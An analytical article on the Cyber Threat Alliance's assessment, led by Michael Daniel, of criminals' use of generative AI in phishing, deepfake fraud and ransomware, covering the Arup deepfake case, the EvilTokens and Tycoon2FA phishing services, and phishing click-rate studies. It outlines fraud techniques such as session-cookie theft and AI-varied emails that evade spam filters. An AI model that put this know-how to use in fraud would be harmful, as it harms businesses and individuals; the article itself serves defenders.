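# Michael Daniel on criminals' use of generative AI in phishing, fraud and ransomware

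## Michael Daniel, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the business of cybercrime

Michael Daniel is president and chief executive of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit association through which cybersecurity companies share information about attacks. From 2012 to 2017 he was the US Cybersecurity Coordinator, a White House post. People in his field have argued about how attackers would use generative AI tools since these became available to the public. Daniel wrote in *Adversarial Use of GenAI*, the abstract of a conference talk, that attackers adopted the tools more slowly than expected.

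Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. A large language model is a generative AI system trained on a large amount of text, and it can write and reply in ordinary language and code. Criminals can use generative AI to make deepfakes, which are generated or altered sound, images or video that imitate a real person.

Many of these crimes begin with social engineering, which means getting into a system or getting money by deceiving a person instead of breaking the technology. Phishing is a common form, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to obtain passwords, money or access. Spear phishing targets a chosen person. In business email compromise, the criminal poses by email as a colleague or supplier and persuades the victim to send a payment to the wrong account. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim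 pays. Ransomware gangs often get into a network by phishing, so the categories overlap a good deal.

### From budgets to security

Daniel came to cybersecurity through budget work. In 1995 he joined the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the federal budget, where he oversaw funding for the intelligence agencies. In the mid-2000s the agencies began asking for billions of dollars for something they called cyber. Daniel recalled in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *Cybercrime*, a podcast interview with Ann Johnson, that nobody in the White House really knew what the agencies were asking for, so the budget director told him and a colleague to find out.

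He has said that the subject caught his interest during a briefing in that period with staff from the National Security Agency and the CIA. He stopped a briefer to ask whether the attackers were getting in through a hole that the government knew about and had a fix for, but nobody had applied the fix. The briefer said that was pretty much right. Daniel decided that the problem was far more one of economic incentives than a technical one, and he has talked about security in those terms ever since.

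Daniel served as Cybersecurity Coordinator from June 2012 to January 2017 and took over the Alliance in February 2017, according to his Dark Reading contributor biography, *Michael Daniel*. He still held the job in November 2026, when Jarvis (2026) quoted him welcoming a new member in *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member*.

Daniel also has a role in the Ransomware Task Force, a private-sector group under the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. In Synack's *Michael Daniel on untangling cybersecurity’s complexity problem*, a podcast episode from the summer of 2024, he said he had been one of its co-chairs since 2021; the institute lists him as co-chair of a working group. Johnson introduced him as co-chair of the "U.S. Joint Ransomware Task Force", a government body, apparently confusing the two similar names.

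### What the Alliance's members share

Four competitors, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, started the Alliance through a handshake agreement. According to *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, security companies in 2014 treated their knowledge of attacks as a competitive advantage and almost never shared it with rivals. The Alliance became a formal non-profit in 2017. By November 2026 it had 39 members, including six founders.

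Daniel argues that companies should share data because no company sees everything. In SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, he compared the old style of competition to boasting that "my inadequate pool of data is better than hers". He wants companies to compete instead on what they do with the data.

Goodwill alone doesn't produce much sharing, so the Alliance makes it a condition of membership. Daniel told Computerworld that in the early days each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day, with an algorithm setting the value of each contribution. He later described a weekly quota that the Alliance grades. In theory it can expel a freeloader, but at the time of the SC Media interview it had never had to. Jenkins, the Alliance's chief analytic officer, explains in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it* that the scoring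 rewards speed and context. Each contribution carries the name of the company that sent it, so a company has to stand by what it submits. In return, members can use everything the others have shared and build it into their own products, sometimes within minutes.

The basic unit of exchange is the indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack that other companies can search for, such as a file's fingerprint or a server's address. Jenkins put the flow at more than 3.5 million indicators a month, though that figure is now some years old. Brown (2026) reported in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that one member, the network security company Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand a week.

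Members also share their research with one another before publishing it, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead, so that the others can protect their customers before the attackers learn they have been spotted. The Alliance and its members occasionally write a Joint Analytic Report from their shared evidence. An early one, in 2015, covered the CryptoWall ransomware family, and the Cyber Threat Alliance (2025) published one on generative AI in January 2025.

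Daniel's favourite example of the system at work is WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak from the Alliance's early days. WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows networking, but security companies initially assumed that it was spreading by email and that they had each failed to catch the email. When the Alliance's members, then 14 in number, compared notes, they found that none of them had seen such an email. Daniel estimated that the comparison shortened the response by 24 to 72 hours.

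Pooled data could settle that question because a malicious email leaves traces, and 14 companies had looked for them and found none. The authorship of an email is much harder to determine. Daniel says the platform holds malicious files, web addresses, server addresses and some context, such as the group that members suspect and the industry it targeted. Virus Bulletin's *Threat intelligence sharing in practice* (2022), a conference presentation about the Alliance, also lists the names of malicious programs, the dates when members first and last saw them, the attackers' techniques and the victim's sector and country, and describes all of the data as technical.

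An Alliance member that catches a phishing email can share the sending server, the address behind the link and the fingerprint of the attachment. These would look the same whether a person or a language model wrote the message. The wording might hold a clue, but fluent English is weak evidence of a language model, since plenty of criminals write it or can pay someone who does. Members may not share the wording widely either. Jenkins says that the Alliance actively discourages them from sharing details of victims, and a good spear-phishing email consists largely of such details.

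Indicators are only a starting point, even for more ordinary questions. Brown says they leave open, for example, what a server was doing and what behaviour went with it, and that the early research helps fill in the background. A judgment about criminals' use of AI therefore has to rely much more on members' research and their analysts' experience than on indicators. If AI seldom appears in the indicators, that is weak evidence that criminals aren't using it.

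Logs of prompts, the instructions that a user types into an AI system, record attackers' use of AI directly, while an indicator at best lets an analyst guess at it. Cisco Talos, the research group of one of the Alliance's founders, collected such logs in 2026 from attackers' own machines, which were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) used the logs to analyse what the attackers had asked for.

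### Cybercrime as an industry

Daniel gave a full account of his view of cybercriminals in May 2024 on Cyber Focus (2024), a podcast from the McCrary Institute at Auburn University. He said that about fifteen years earlier cybercrime was "artisanal", with one person or a small group doing everything. It had since industrialised, he said, and the hacker in a hoodie in his mother's basement was no longer the main part of the business.

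Different specialists now handle each part of the work. Some groups only break into companies' networks and sell the access. Others build ransomware kits, which they sell or license. Their customers carry out the attacks, or "hit the button", as Daniel puts it. Victims mostly pay in cryptocurrency, which still doesn't buy very much, so the attackers need launderers to turn it into dollars or euros through the legitimate financial system. "Bulletproof" hosts support the whole business by renting out servers and ignoring complaints about what their customers do with them.

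The interview did not touch on AI, but if criminals divide the work like this, a new AI tool can find buyers without transforming cybercrime as a whole. A language model that writes convincing messages is useful to the people who sell access, and one that writes code is useful to the people who build kits, though neither helps the launderer much. A business that is making good money also has no pressing reason to change its methods. Daniel had told Johnson the year before that criminals can be more sophisticated when they need to be, and added, "They don't often need to be, unfortunately." That would partly explain slow adoption, if adoption was in fact slow. It also suggests that criminals would move quickly once a tool clearly paid for itself.

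Cybercriminals can take their time because they run so little risk. Daniel said that someone who robs a shop or steals a car has about a 50% chance of being arrested and prosecuted, compared with less than half a percent for cybercrime. He thought the figures came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but he wasn't sure and gave no title or date, so they are best treated as a rough indication of scale.

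Even so, the gap is enormous, and it grows with every offence. If each robbery carries an even chance of arrest, a robber who commits three has a seven in eight chance of being arrested at least once. A cybercriminal with a half-percent chance of arrest per offence could commit well over a hundred before an arrest became more likely than not. That average overstates the risk for many cybercriminals, because some governments, Russia's above all, find it in their interest to shelter them, and local police will never go after them.

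Daniel therefore doesn't expect arrests to be the main tool. He wants governments and companies to attack the business side of cybercrime so often that the press stops reporting it. The World Economic Forum's Cybercrime Atlas, which he helped start, maps the suppliers. If criminals all use the same four services to cash out, he said, the police know whom to target. He conceded that other services would replace them. The aim is to make cybercrime harder and less profitable, since he doesn't think anyone will ever stop it altogether.

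### Ransomware, email fraud and AI in July 2023

Daniel recorded the conversation with Johnson in mid-July 2023, while businesses were still working out what to make of language models. When she asked which threats were emerging that year, he said he was struck by how consistent they were. He would tell the leaders of a medium-sized company almost anywhere that the two biggest threats were still ransomware and business email compromise.

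He did see changes in how the ransomware gangs applied pressure, though none of these tactics needed AI. The gangs had already moved to double extortion, in which they steal data as well as locking it and threaten to release it. Some had gone on to triple extortion, also threatening to knock the victim's website offline by flooding it with traffic. Others were sending harassing texts to executives and telephoning their spouses. Daniel's explanation was again economic. Companies had got better at coping with locked data and he thought a smaller share of them were paying, so the gangs were looking for new ways to make them pay.

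Near the end of the same answer, Daniel listed language models among new ways of being online, along with the growing number of devices connected to the internet. He said language models would bring some security threats, as any new technology does when people deploy it, but he did not say what the threats would be or how soon they would come. Johnson promised to return to generative AI in a moment, but the conversation did not come back to it.

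The forecast is cautious and hard to get wrong. Daniel's claim that the main threats had stayed the same is more substantial, but it rested on his experience and on what the Alliance's members were seeing, because nobody had good totals. He said the criminal economy was in the billions, if not the trillions, but that more precise estimates were hard to come by. He hoped that new laws requiring organisations to report serious incidents would produce data on how often attacks happen and where.

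A year later, in the Synack interview, he said that phishing was fundamentally a matter of psychology, which technical products could only partly address. The Paris Olympics had just begun, and Daniel wasn't sure that AI would drive the wave of scams there that many people were predicting. But he wanted everyone to watch how criminals used AI at those Games, to get a sense of how much worse the problem could become at later ones.

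## What the Alliance found in 2024 and 2025

Daniel addressed attackers' use of AI in a talk for AVAR 2024, a conference run by an association of Asian antivirus researchers. He wrote in the abstract that speculation on the subject had "run rampant" since generative AI tools became public, but that adoption had been slower than expected and AI had not fundamentally altered the cybersecurity landscape. He planned to present the findings of a draft Joint Analytic Report, review the evidence to date, and discuss what might change in the near term.

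Daniel did not say whose expectations he meant, and the abstract gives no figure for adoption. If he meant the expectations set by the rampant speculation, adoption could have been quite fast by ordinary standards and still have fallen short of them.

### The January 2025 report

The Alliance announced the finished report, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Generative AI*, on 14 January 2025. Part I covers attackers who use generative AI, and Part II covers attacks on the AI systems themselves. The working committee that contributed to the report included Health-ISAC (2025), a non-profit through which health organisations share information about threats, although most of the Alliance's members are security companies.

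According to Help Net Security's *Malicious actors' GenAI use has yet to match the hype*, the report draws on data and case studies available to the Alliance's members. Much of the AI use it lists is deception through faked video and images, cloned voices, and convincing emails and websites. AI also helps attackers with malicious code, though a person still has to add to the output and adjust it. Some attackers use AI to run botnets, networks of hijacked computers, more efficiently. The other uses it lists are disinformation and networks of fake social media accounts controlled by AI.

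That group is wider than the criminals Daniel usually talks about. The report includes election disinformation, which comes more often from governments and political groups than from people after money.

The Alliance's analysts concluded that AI had so far brought "incremental improvements in adversary capabilities" and had not created entirely new threats. It had made attackers more efficient and allowed people with less skill to attempt attacks.

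This conclusion is only partly reassuring, because it is about kinds of attack and leaves open how much damage the familiar kinds will do. If AI let criminals send ten times as many convincing emails as before, many more people would lose money, even though the threat would not be new.

The conclusion also differs from Daniel's remark about slow adoption, and the report's evidence supports the conclusion better than the remark. Case studies can show what attackers do with AI, but they are a poor guide to how many attackers use it, because nobody picks them at random and cases in which AI played no part don't get written up.

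The Alliance recommends regular software updates, offline backups and multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. This advice fits its conclusion that the attacks are mostly familiar, because familiar defences should then mostly still work.

### Possible, demonstrated and observed uses

People arguing about criminal AI tend to confuse what AI might do for criminals, what researchers have shown it can do, and what investigators have caught criminals doing. Livesay (2025) noted in *Nonprofit Cyber Threat Alliance reports outline threats impacting, emanating from AI tools* that the Alliance's two reports cover both present and future threats, so their claims need to be sorted in the same way.

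Possible uses are the easiest to write about, and writers can mix them with observed ones within a few lines. *An Examination of How Cyber Threat Actors Can Leverage Generative AI Platforms*, published in June 2024 by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, mixes the two. The title is about what attackers *can* do, but in the summary CIS wrote that attackers were already using the platforms in their campaigns and looking for ways around the usage rules. CIS then wrote that the role of generative AI in cybersecurity "remains fluid".

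The consultancy Thomas Murray describes a malicious program, in Windows and Linux versions, that uses AI to generate its own scripts for stealing and locking files. It generates them locally rather than through a remote AI service, which makes it harder to detect. Copies turned up on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, but their presence there is not evidence that anyone had attacked a victim with the program. Thomas Murray judged that it was probably a proof of concept and not a threat in active use.

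Evidence of observed use has to come from an actual attack. The security company CrowdStrike found that a ransomware group called APT INC had used a script written by a language model to irreversibly destroy data on its victims' machines. It also found criminals using decoy websites written by language models to mislead people who arrived through malicious advertisements.

The Alliance presents its list as things attackers were doing at the time. That is plausible for every item, and for deepfakes there is often a recording to examine. The claim about the barrier to entry is harder to support by observation. An investigator would have to find an attacker who succeeded with AI and show that they would have failed without it, and attackers don't usually leave evidence of that. Most people who make the claim are probably reasoning from what the tools can do.

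The statement that malicious code still needed human input and tweaking applies to the AI tools available up to the end of 2024, and it was always going to become outdated faster than the rest of the report.

"No entirely new threats" means that the analysts had not found any. How strongly this suggests that none existed depends on how likely the analysts were to notice one.

### Detecting machine-written messages

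The main weakness in the Alliance's evidence is that it is hard to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a polished email. Analysts can be fairly sure in a few cases, such as when a careless criminal pastes in the chatbot's introductory remark along with the email, or when investigators obtain the prompts. Because competent criminals delete the remark, the number of confirmed cases is a minimum, and the true number could be far higher.

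Some analysts make the opposite mistake and attribute every well-written email to AI. The two errors can produce very different figures from the same emails. Suppose a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 phishing emails, and all 100 are fluent. People wrote the other 900, and half of those are fluent too. An analyst who attributes every fluent email to AI will count 550, more than five times the true number. Counting only the emails with an obvious sign of AI might turn up two.

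Both analysts' judgments are understandable. The first would say, with some justification, that phishing emails used to be full of mistakes. If the share of fluent emails jumped soon after language models became publicly available, AI would be a plausible cause. But translation software has also been improving.

CrowdStrike's account of one campaign shows how easily uncertainty about the use of AI can be lost. In March 2024 criminals used email templates to spread Snake Keylogger, a program that records what victims type. CrowdStrike described the templates as "likely" the work of a language model, but in the same sentence called the campaign one of its earliest "confirmed" instances of malicious content from such a model. The judgment may well be right, but "likely" is a weaker claim than "confirmed", and anyone who counts such cases will probably record this one as confirmed.

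In September 2025, the business school MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security suggested that generative AI powered 80% of ransomware attacks. The IT company Advania reviewed such reports in *The rise of AI in cyber threats* and said the figure had drawn criticism. Advania thought attackers were using AI to lower the barrier to entry and speed up common tasks, not to run a new kind of fully autonomous campaign.

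A figure like 80% would be hard to establish. A researcher would need to know how criminals had prepared a representative sample of attacks, but victims are mostly left with locked files and perhaps the original email. The word "powered" is also vague, since it could cover both an attack that a machine carried out entirely and a ransom note that somebody ran through a chatbot to fix the grammar.

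This problem weakens Daniel's claim about slow adoption much more than the Alliance's claim about new threats. Criminals can widely adopt AI for writing emails without anybody noticing, because the emails look like good versions of what they sent before. An entirely new kind of attack would usually show in what happened to the victim. Analysts might be slow to work out that AI was responsible, but they would know the attack was unfamiliar.

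Chelsea Conard, an analyst at the Alliance, suggested through Help Net Security that employees who receive an emailed request ask whether they initiated it and whether the message is consistent with earlier exchanges. Conard also recommended process checks, such as having two people approve a request. A fraudulent payment request should fail these checks whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Other assessments from the same period

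Several other organisations reached conclusions close to the Alliance's. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they were looking at different evidence.

In April 2025 CIS returned to the subject in *The Evolving Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Cyber Threat Landscape* and judged that malicious use of generative AI was "in a transitional period". CIS said attackers were exploring the technology and its use was growing, but they still relied on more traditional methods. It said adoption was not yet widespread because of technical barriers, defences and the proven reliability of conventional attacks. The last reason is very close to Daniel's view that criminals don't often need to be more sophisticated.

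CIS works closely with US state and local governments, whose networks could give it independent evidence. But organisations in this field read one another's reports, and it is unclear how much CIS relied, in reaching its judgment, on cases that the Alliance's members had not seen.

Google had a better claim to independence. In January 2025, the same month the Alliance's report came out, it published an analysis of how attackers were using its own AI system, Gemini. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, later summed up the finding by saying that attackers had been using Gemini mostly for productivity gains. Google could examine what people asked Gemini to do, but not what they did with other systems, including models that criminals run on their own machines. Still, Google started from the opposite end of the attack and reached much the same conclusion as the Alliance,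 which was the best support the Alliance's finding had at the time.

Cisco Talos researchers also wrote that AI "didn't completely rock the threat landscape" in 2024, though they warned that AI agents and automated searches for software flaws could cause serious trouble in 2025. Their agreement is weaker confirmation of the Alliance's findings because Cisco helped relaunch the Alliance in 2017, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Cyber Threat Alliance Expands* (2017), and Cisco's findings may have contributed to the Alliance's report.

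Check Point and Fortinet took part in the same relaunch, and both sounded far more alarmed in 2025. In the blurb for Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), Check Point says AI is "powering a new era of cyber threats" and invites the reader to fight back with AI-driven defence. Check Point sells security products, so some of this is salesmanship. The report's introduction is milder. Check Point's researchers wrote there that AI improves efficiency, scale and impact for both businesses and attackers, and the Alliance would probably agree.

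Fortinet's report on 2024 described a marked acceleration in cybercrime. According to *AI-powered cyberattacks surge as criminals exploit new tools* (Hipolito, 2025), Fortinet linked it to automation and ready-made attack tools as well as AI. Criminals had automation and ready-made tools long before language models, so the acceleration can't simply be credited to AI, despite the article's headline.

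CrowdStrike was not part of the 2017 relaunch. In a post that drew on its 2025 Global Threat Report, it called malicious use of AI "largely iterative" and wrote that truly novel uses were still rare, though experimentation was growing. MSSP Alert's *Generative AI Pervading All Aspects of Cyberthreats, CrowdStrike Says* (2025) covered another CrowdStrike report, released in August 2025. The article describes the use of AI for malware, break-ins, phishing and disguise, including North Korea's growing use of deepfakes to place workers in IT jobs under false identities. Its headline is much stronger than anything the Alliance wrote in January, but nearly all of these uses would have fitted on the Alliance's list.

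A more serious challenge came in November 2025 from Google, whose January findings had closely matched the Alliance's. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that within the past year attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while they run. Joyce wrote, a little more cautiously, that attackers were "experimenting with" deploying such malware. Even by Joyce's account, this was the first strong candidate for something the Alliance had said did not yet exist. It does not make the January conclusion wrong, since the analysts had qualified it with "so far".

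By 2026 researchers had much better evidence of what attackers ask AI to do, including the prompt logs that Biasini analysed and a study from the AI company Anthropic. In that study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) drew on a year of investigations and matched real attacks to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Their findings cast doubt on the usual practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use. This would make sense if AI was supplying skills the attackers lacked, as the Alliance had suggested when it wrote about lower barriers to entry.

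Research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 also supported the Alliance's broader conclusion. It showed AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

### Daniel's later statements

Daniel does not appear to have publicly repeated or revised the overall finding since the report came out. The closest example is an interview with The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, during a World Economic Forum event in Dubai in October 2025. *We're continuously under attack* (Reynolds, 2025) opens with a warning from experts at the event about "AI-adept criminals", but Daniel's quoted remarks are about other subjects. He said that people can do something to reduce their own risk, but that governments need policies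 that take more of the burden off individuals. He also called for diplomatic and economic pressure on countries that harbour cybercriminals.

Daniel said that society would have to develop ways "to cope with those technologies". He may have meant AI as well as quantum computing, but he immediately turned to quantum computing and encryption.

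## Phishing, fraud and deepfakes

According to Help Net Security, the Alliance concluded in its report that AI had made attackers faster at producing convincing deepfakes, phishing campaigns and investment scams, but not smarter. Daniel did not mention any particular kind of fraud in his own abstract.

"Quicker" and "convincing" are separate claims, and a criminal can profit from speed alone. There is good evidence that AI makes criminals faster. There is much less evidence that it deceives people better than a competent criminal does, although one widely quoted statistic seems to prove that it does.

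### The stages of a fraud

A fraudster who wants to tailor a message has to choose a target and research them, which is slow. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves doing this by hand for four people. They needed about 23 minutes to gather public information on each person and another 10 to write the email. Their AI tool did both jobs for about four cents an email. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it had found the wrong person. The saving is large, although the tool had an easier start than a criminal's might, because the targets had signed up for a study and given their university and field.

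AI companies' safety rules do little to prevent people from using AI to write phishing emails because, as Heiding and colleagues point out, a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. According to a Fox News article about a 2025 security report, criminals can also pay about $500 a month for GoMailPro, a tool that uses ChatGPT to produce thousands of emails, each worded a little differently to get past spam filters.

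Scammers have to keep a conversation going with every victim who answers, in the right language and often at odd hours, and AI can now do much of this too. Fox News described another tool, the X137 Telegram Console, that uses Google's Gemini to answer chat messages automatically and can chat with several victims at once. Sellers do exaggerate their use of AI, though. The makers of one data-stealing program advertised AI text recognition, but researchers found that the feature used older technology.

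Imitating a voice has also become easy. Tom Cross, head of threat research at GetReal Security, tested voice changers that work during a live call. He told a conference in April 2026 that his imitation voice had passed the most sophisticated voice-recognition systems he had tried, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deepfakes and malware* (2026). A caller using a voice changer still has to know what to say and react when the victim hesitates, unless the criminals also use a language model to conduct the conversation.

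Moving the money is the step of a fraud that depends most on people. Fraudsters often use money mules, who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on. Microsoft (2025), in its Digital Defense Report, described regional centres of business email compromise where criminals recruit mules and launder the proceeds. One Nigerian group that Microsoft tracks manages mules in the United States. AI could write the recruitment messages, but fraudsters still need real accounts and have to empty them before the banks notice.

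### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much the last stage matters:

return = messages sent × share deceived × share of those that yields money × average loss − costs

The numbers below are invented. In the second column, AI lets a gang send ten times as many messages and deceive twice the share of people who receive them. In the third, the gang has the same AI, but its money mules can move only $20,000 before banks close the mules' accounts.

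| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, laundering limited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Messages sent | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share deceived | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of those that yields money | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average loss | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total before any limit | $10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Amount the gang can collect | $10,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Costs | $2,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
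| **Return** | **$8,000** | **$195,000** | **$15,000** |

AI multiplies the gang's return by about 24 if laundering is unlimited, but less than doubles it with the limit. If the mules could move only $10,000, the gang would have been at its limit before it adopted AI, and AI could add at most the $2,000 saved on costs.

Real limits are less rigid, because a gang with more victims than bank accounts can pay mules more and recruit more of them. Some of the profit from AI would then go to the launderers, and the limit would rise over time. But a jump in phishing emails need not mean a similar jump in stolen money.

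Heiding and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136. They had no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, with a median of 2.35%. On those assumptions, an email from a human expert and one from the AI both earn about $1.70 on average. AI is more profitable in their estimate because they counted one minute of work for its email and thirty for the expert's.

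That is a gain in efficiency, as the Alliance described. But Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledged that this probably made their profit figures too high.

### Microsoft's 450% figure

A statistic in Microsoft's March 2026 blog post *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* seems to show that AI makes phishing more convincing. Microsoft wrote that it was seeing 54% of recipients click when attackers build AI into phishing, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. It called this a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, which is an increase of 350%.

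Microsoft's figure almost certainly comes from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, although the wording suggests that Microsoft had measured criminals' campaigns. The study's results were 12% and 54%, and the same two percentages had appeared in Microsoft's Digital Defense Report five months earlier, in a paragraph with a note citing the study. The note is attached to a sentence about profits, not the one about clicks.

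Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. They told the participants to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing. They then randomly assigned them to four groups:

- The control group received a spam email that the researchers had toned down until it got past spam filters. 12% clicked.
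- Another group received an email by human experts, who wrote a single message about research jobs for everyone in the group. 54% clicked.
- AI researched each person in a third group and wrote them a personal email, with no human help. 54% clicked.
- The last group received AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. 56% clicked.

The 450% figure compares AI with the spam. AI had no advantage over the human experts. The experiment is good evidence that a well-aimed email works far better than a generic one, but people knew that already. Its new finding is that AI could match the experts with a tiny fraction of the labour.

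The groups were also very small. The percentages imply that 14 of 26 people clicked on the fully automated emails and 3 of 26 on the spam. By a standard calculation, the true rates could plausibly be from 35% to 71% for the automated emails and from 4% to 29% for the spam. The difference is probably real, but "4.5 times" is far too precise. The participants were university people who had agreed to receive emails, so staff in an accounts department may click at different rates.

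The AI emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models might do better. Testing this realistically is awkward because it means deceiving people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used ratings of how suspicious emails looked in its user study, because measuring how well they worked on their targets raised ethical concerns.

### The Arup case

In January 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email, apparently from the UK office, about a secret transaction. Magramo reported for CNN in *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* that the worker at first suspected phishing, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. He sent HK$200 million, about $25.6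 million, in 15 transfers.

The Hong Kong Government said the money went to five local bank accounts. The worker discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Fortune (2024) reported that a week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's inquiries. Arup confirmed in May that the criminals had used fake voices and images, but said they had not compromised its internal systems.

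In *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*, a Hong Kong police superintendent said that the criminals had made the deepfake videos in advance from footage on YouTube, and that the fake colleagues never talked with the victim. Fox News nevertheless later described the deepfakes as live. The fake finance chief mostly gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. The criminals sent further payment instructions by instant message, China Daily (2024) reported.

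If the police are right, asking the finance chief one question might have exposed the fraud. The criminals' use of AI to overcome the worker's suspicion was decisive, but they still had to plan the approach and arrange five bank accounts.

Arup's loss was also exceptional. Hong Kong recorded only three deepfake video scams between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year says security chief*. The other two involved HK$200,000 and HK$4 million. Others may have gone unreported or unrecognised.

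Criminals no longer have to avoid questions, because deepfakes can now run live. James McQuiggan, who spoke at the same 2026 conference as Cross, moved in front of a phone camera and appeared live on screen with someone else's face and body. He had also made a realistic 30-second deepfake of a fellow speaker in four minutes.

### EvilTokens and Tycoon2FA

In 2026 Microsoft and its partners disrupted two large criminal services that rented out phishing tools. One of them, EvilTokens, relied heavily on AI, but the other, Tycoon2FA, grew much bigger with no obvious need for it.

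Tycoon2FA appeared in August 2023 and rented out fake sign-in pages for services such as Microsoft 365 and Gmail. When a victim typed a password, the page passed it to the real service, which asked for a second proof of identity. Once the victim supplied it, Tycoon2FA captured the session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a user signed in. The criminal could then use the account without logging in.

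The trick defeats the texted codes and phone prompts that many companies use for multi-factor authentication, so the Alliance's advice to adopt it needs to be more specific. Microsoft recommends passkeys or physical security keys, which won't work on a fake site.

Tycoon2FA's customers sent tens of millions of phishing messages a month. At its peak, the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) gives several reasons for this that don't involve AI. Access cost $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, the service came with ready-made templates, and customers needed little skill. It had probably also gained customers when investigators disrupted its rivals. Other criminal services handled the mass mailing, according to Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026).

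Some customers may well have written their emails with AI, and it would be hard to tell, but AI doesn't seem to explain the scale. Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of the service's domains in March 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) says the disruption contributed to sustained declines in several major phishing techniques. Criminals still had access to language models, so good writing was evidently not enough to make up for the lost infrastructure.

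EvilTokens, a cybercrime service, launched in February 2026. Its main feature was a chatbot that searched a victim's stolen inbox for trusted relationships, payment approvals and other details useful for fraud. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, quoted Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit as saying that AI helped the criminals decide "who to target, who to impersonate". The developers of EvilTokens also built parts of the platform with AI.

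The crime was still business email compromise, but EvilTokens did much more than polish emails. Reading thousands of messages to work out who approves payments takes patience and some knowledge of business, and EvilTokens sold that ability to anyone who could pay. This is the best evidence here against the Alliance's view that AI had not made attackers smarter, although its analysts were describing 2024.

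About 1,000 criminals used EvilTokens, and investigators linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. Customers paid $1,500 to join and then a recurring $500, much more than Tycoon2FA charged. Presumably they expected the extra tools to earn back the higher price, but it is unclear how often that happened. Microsoft could link only 13 FBI complaints to the service, with losses of about $1.7 million. It considers that figure conservative because many victims never report fraud. Even so, the number of compromised inboxes is a poor guide to the number of successful thefts.

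Microsoft and its partners began seizing the service's websites under a court order of 15 September. Three days later London police arrested two men, whom they later released on bail.

### Checks that survive a perfect imitation

Besides dual approval, Conard recommended tools that look for signs of manipulation, such as mismatched audio. In case the tools fall short, Conard also suggested checking through more than one channel and agreeing on authentication phrases in advance. Detection tools cannot identify a perfect imitation, and checking whether a message fits earlier exchanges becomes unreliable once a criminal has read the inbox.

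Employees can still verify a request through a second channel, provided they choose the channel themselves. In the Arup case, the criminals used email, video and instant messages, so all of the worker's channels led back to them. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would have been a check, because a perfect copy of somebody's voice doesn't let a criminal answer that person's phone. The Cloud Security Alliance, a separate organisation, also advises companies to verify a payment instruction from a video call through an established system.

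A second approval helps only if the person giving it checks independently. Police said the criminals had told other Arup employees to attend the fake meeting too, and an approver who had watched the same call would add little protection.

An agreed phrase works against a cloned voice because the criminal can't learn it from public recordings. It fails if it is stored in a mailbox the criminal can read, or if staff excuse a caller who poses as a flustered executive and says he has forgotten it.

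The security company IOActive (2025) recommends much the same checks as Conard, plus timed holds on payments. A hold would have suited the Arup case, where the transfers were spread over several days and one call to head office ended the fraud. Cross proposed similar rules for resetting employees' logins, including requiring two sign-offs from the help desk and having a manager vouch for the person. He also suggested a video call with no virtual background, but live deepfakes make that the weakest of his checks.

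## Malware and ransomware

The Alliance's list of AI uses included botnets and malicious code that still needed human work. Help Net Security does not mention ransomware groups in its summary of the findings. Botnets are the listed use closest to ransomware, because a gang that threatens to flood a victim's website with traffic usually needs one.

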